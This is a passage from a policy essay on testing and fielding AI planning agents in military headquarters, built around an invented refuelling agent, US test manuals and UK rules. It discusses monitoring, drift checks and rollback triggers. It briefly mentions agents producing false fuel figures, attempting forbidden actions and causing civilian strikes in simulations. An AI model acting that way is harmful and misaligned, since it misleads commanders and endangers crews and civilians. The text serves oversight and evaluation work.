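Operational testing has never reproduced war. Crews shoot at target drones instead of enemy pilots, and safety officers close the range in bad weather. Armed forces still learn enough from such tests to use their equipment and to find faults that would have killed people. Requiring an exercise to match a real campaign before anyone may field an agent would keep every agent out of service forever.

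Delaying fielding also has drawbacks. In the first invented trial, teams produced executable plans in 51 of 72 attempts with the agent and 35 of 72 without it. If a headquarters re-planned twice a day for 60 days and those rates held, it would produce about 27 fewer executable plans without the agent.

But errors with false fuel figures were more common with the agent, occurring in five of 18 attempts, compared with one of 18 without it. If one problem in 20 contained a false figure, the agent would add between one and two such errors over the 60 days. On these numbers, withholding it makes sense only if acting on a false figure does roughly 20 times as much harm as having no executable plan. It might do that much harm, because a staff without a plan can cancel flights, while crews with a plan based on a false figure take off. The difference in errors could also be due to chance. Still, the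 calculation shows that refusing to field an imperfect agent isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

This argument is stronger for limited fielding of an agent than for fielding it everywhere. A missile changes little in the three months after it passes its tests, so whatever the tests missed stays roughly constant. In that time, an agent may get a new model and a fuller memory, and commanders may start using it for jobs that nobody tested.

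Some of the delay is also avoidable. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the Pentagon adapt its test-safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because an uncrewed vehicle that fails doesn't endanger people the way a crewed one does. If tests were cheaper and quicker, the military would lose less by waiting for them. CNAS also warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations, so laboratory scores can't simply replace the exercises.

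### Limited missions, staged release and expiry dates

An official can approve a conventional system for years of service after reading its test report. Richard and colleagues describe fielding an agent as a continuing decision, because some of the necessary evidence appears only once the agent is in use. The official has to decide what the agent may do now, what would change that decision, and when the evidence becomes too old to rely on.

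The invented headquarters fields its agent under this order:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Approved use | Re-planning refuelling and airlift after the loss of one base, with telephones and databases working |
| Placement | Action after approval; no action unless vetoed |
| Release | One headquarters for 30 days, then two more if the first reports no serious error |
| Monitoring | The 40 drift problems every week; an officer re-plans one problem in 20 by hand |
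| Return to advice on request | Any attempt at a forbidden action, or two weekly scores in a row below 87% |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when the language model changes, whichever comes first |
| Responsible officer | The J-3 director, by name |

In a war there are no known correct answers to score the agent's plans against, so an officer re-plans some of the problems by hand. At two problems a day, this gives only one check every ten days, which is too few to measure the error rate. The checks do keep at least one officer practised at planning by hand, and they may reveal that the agent has begun to favour a particular base. The drift problems give a more regular measure, provided testers compare each score with the original baseline, because comparing it only with recent weeks can miss a slow decline.

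The 90-day period is a guess. Richard and colleagues name calibration as a primary unsolved problem, because nobody knows how much an agent's behaviour must change before it needs new tests or must leave service. The headquarters could start with a short period and lengthen it if successive retests show little change. A date has a great advantage over a rule about behaviour because everyone can see when it has passed.

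Not every repair should require testing to start over. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices get advance approval for a defined range of modifications, and Richard and colleagues suggest a similar plan for military agents. In the invented case, the plan lets the developer correct the spelling of a base name after an overnight run of the simulation problems. It does not cover a new language model, because changing the model can alter behaviour a great deal even when the task stays the same. Drinkall found an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation with Meta's LLaMA-3.1 and 0.90 with Gemini 2.5.

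An expiry date is hardest to enforce in the middle of a campaign. By then the staff may depend on the agent, and the officer responsible will want to extend the approval without new evidence. If the staff practise working without the agent every month, the officer can more easily let the approval lapse. If the officer does extend the approval, the order requires a written reason and a new expiry date, and the agent may only give advice on request until the retest is finished.

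### American rules and the emphasis on speed

*DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the Pentagon's rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Many of these rules would suit an agent well. Testers must use independent data that the developers haven't seen. They must evaluate whether users can predict the system's actions and react when it does something unexpected. Programme managers must decide which events after fielding will trigger new tests, and test organisations must support ways to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

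But the manual doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Department of Defense planned to update the manual once procedures for testing both had matured. The invented refuelling agent therefore falls outside the main rules written for systems like it, although test plans under the manual must account for hallucinations.

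The exclusion still seems to be in force. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, whose latest entry dates from July 2026, lists no change to the manual since December 2024. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, also dates the broader instruction on operational testing, 5000.98, to December 2024. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on tests done while engineers are still building a system, which can't replace an operational test.

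The office that would have to update the manual has shrunk. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get an independent view of whether weapons work. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the director's office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that some of its work was redundant, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The cut left fewer people to check the plans and results of the services' own operational test agencies, just as the department was buying systems that its test manual didn't cover. Those agencies carry out most of the tests, so the amount of testing didn't fall by half.

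The January 2026 AI strategy added pressure to move quickly. The Department of War (2026) asserts in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gives no figures for either risk. The balance surely differs between a tool that drafts fuel plans and one that proposes targets. The strategy also lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, alongside contracting and permission to connect to networks. It sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* reports that the Chief Digital and AI Office is in charge of eliminating blockers. The same office leads the Agent Network.

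The board can't waive testing that Congress requires by law, including operational tests before full production of major weapons. It could presumably waive parts of Manual 5000.101, which is the department's own document. Waiving a duplicate form would help everyone, including testers, but waiving an independent set of test problems would not.

The Department of War also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. The invented headquarters needs four days to train its teams, six for the trial and up to 60 for the final report, or up to 70 in all, so it can't complete a full trial of every new model in 30 days. It does have time for a partial retest, because the simulation problems run overnight and shadow mode takes another day. The deadline is workable if a bad result can stop the update, but the strategy doesn't make clear whether it can.

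Exercises also have a direct incentive to include AI, because those that don't "meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities" will have their funding reviewed. A commander could satisfy that requirement by running a fair comparison with an agent or by adding one for show. The strategy's measures of success, which include speed of deployment, system usage and mission impact, won't necessarily distinguish the two. Only mission impact could show whether the agent helps, and only in comparison with staffs working without it. The Department of War has also told its digital and AI office to write criteria for robust experimentation, which would be an obvious place to require that comparison.

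The Agent Network is an early test of how these rules and pressures work together. The strategy required a first demonstration of each pace-setting project within six months, by 9 July 2026, and the department launched the network two weeks before that deadline. In the announcement, quoted by Richard and colleagues, the department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. If the network's agents run on language models, which seems likely, Manual 5000.101 doesn't cover them. Nothing public seems to show which organisation will carry out the operational evaluation, or what result would keep an agent out of service. Publishing the claims of an assurance case, while keeping its evidence classified, would make the promise much easier to check.

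### British rules on dependable AI

Britain's main rules, which appear to remain in force, are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. The directive turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties that apply from a system's design to its retirement. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, teams must assess ethical risks, and the most serious risks go to senior officials or ministers. The directive covers AI broadly and, unlike the American manual, doesn't seem to exclude generative models.

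For the refuelling agent, the British directive would probably make it clearer who is accountable for the decision. The American manual is more specific about how to test, especially about data the developer hasn't seen and events that should trigger a retest. A headquarters would want both, and neither document prevents it from adopting the other's better ideas.

British forces have also long required safety cases for military equipment. A safety case deals with harm to people, so the refuelling team would also need to argue that the plans are good enough to fight with. The Nimrod had both a safety case and officials responsible for it. The officer who signs for an agent therefore needs enough time to read the argument, access to the logs, and a superior who will accept a refusal.
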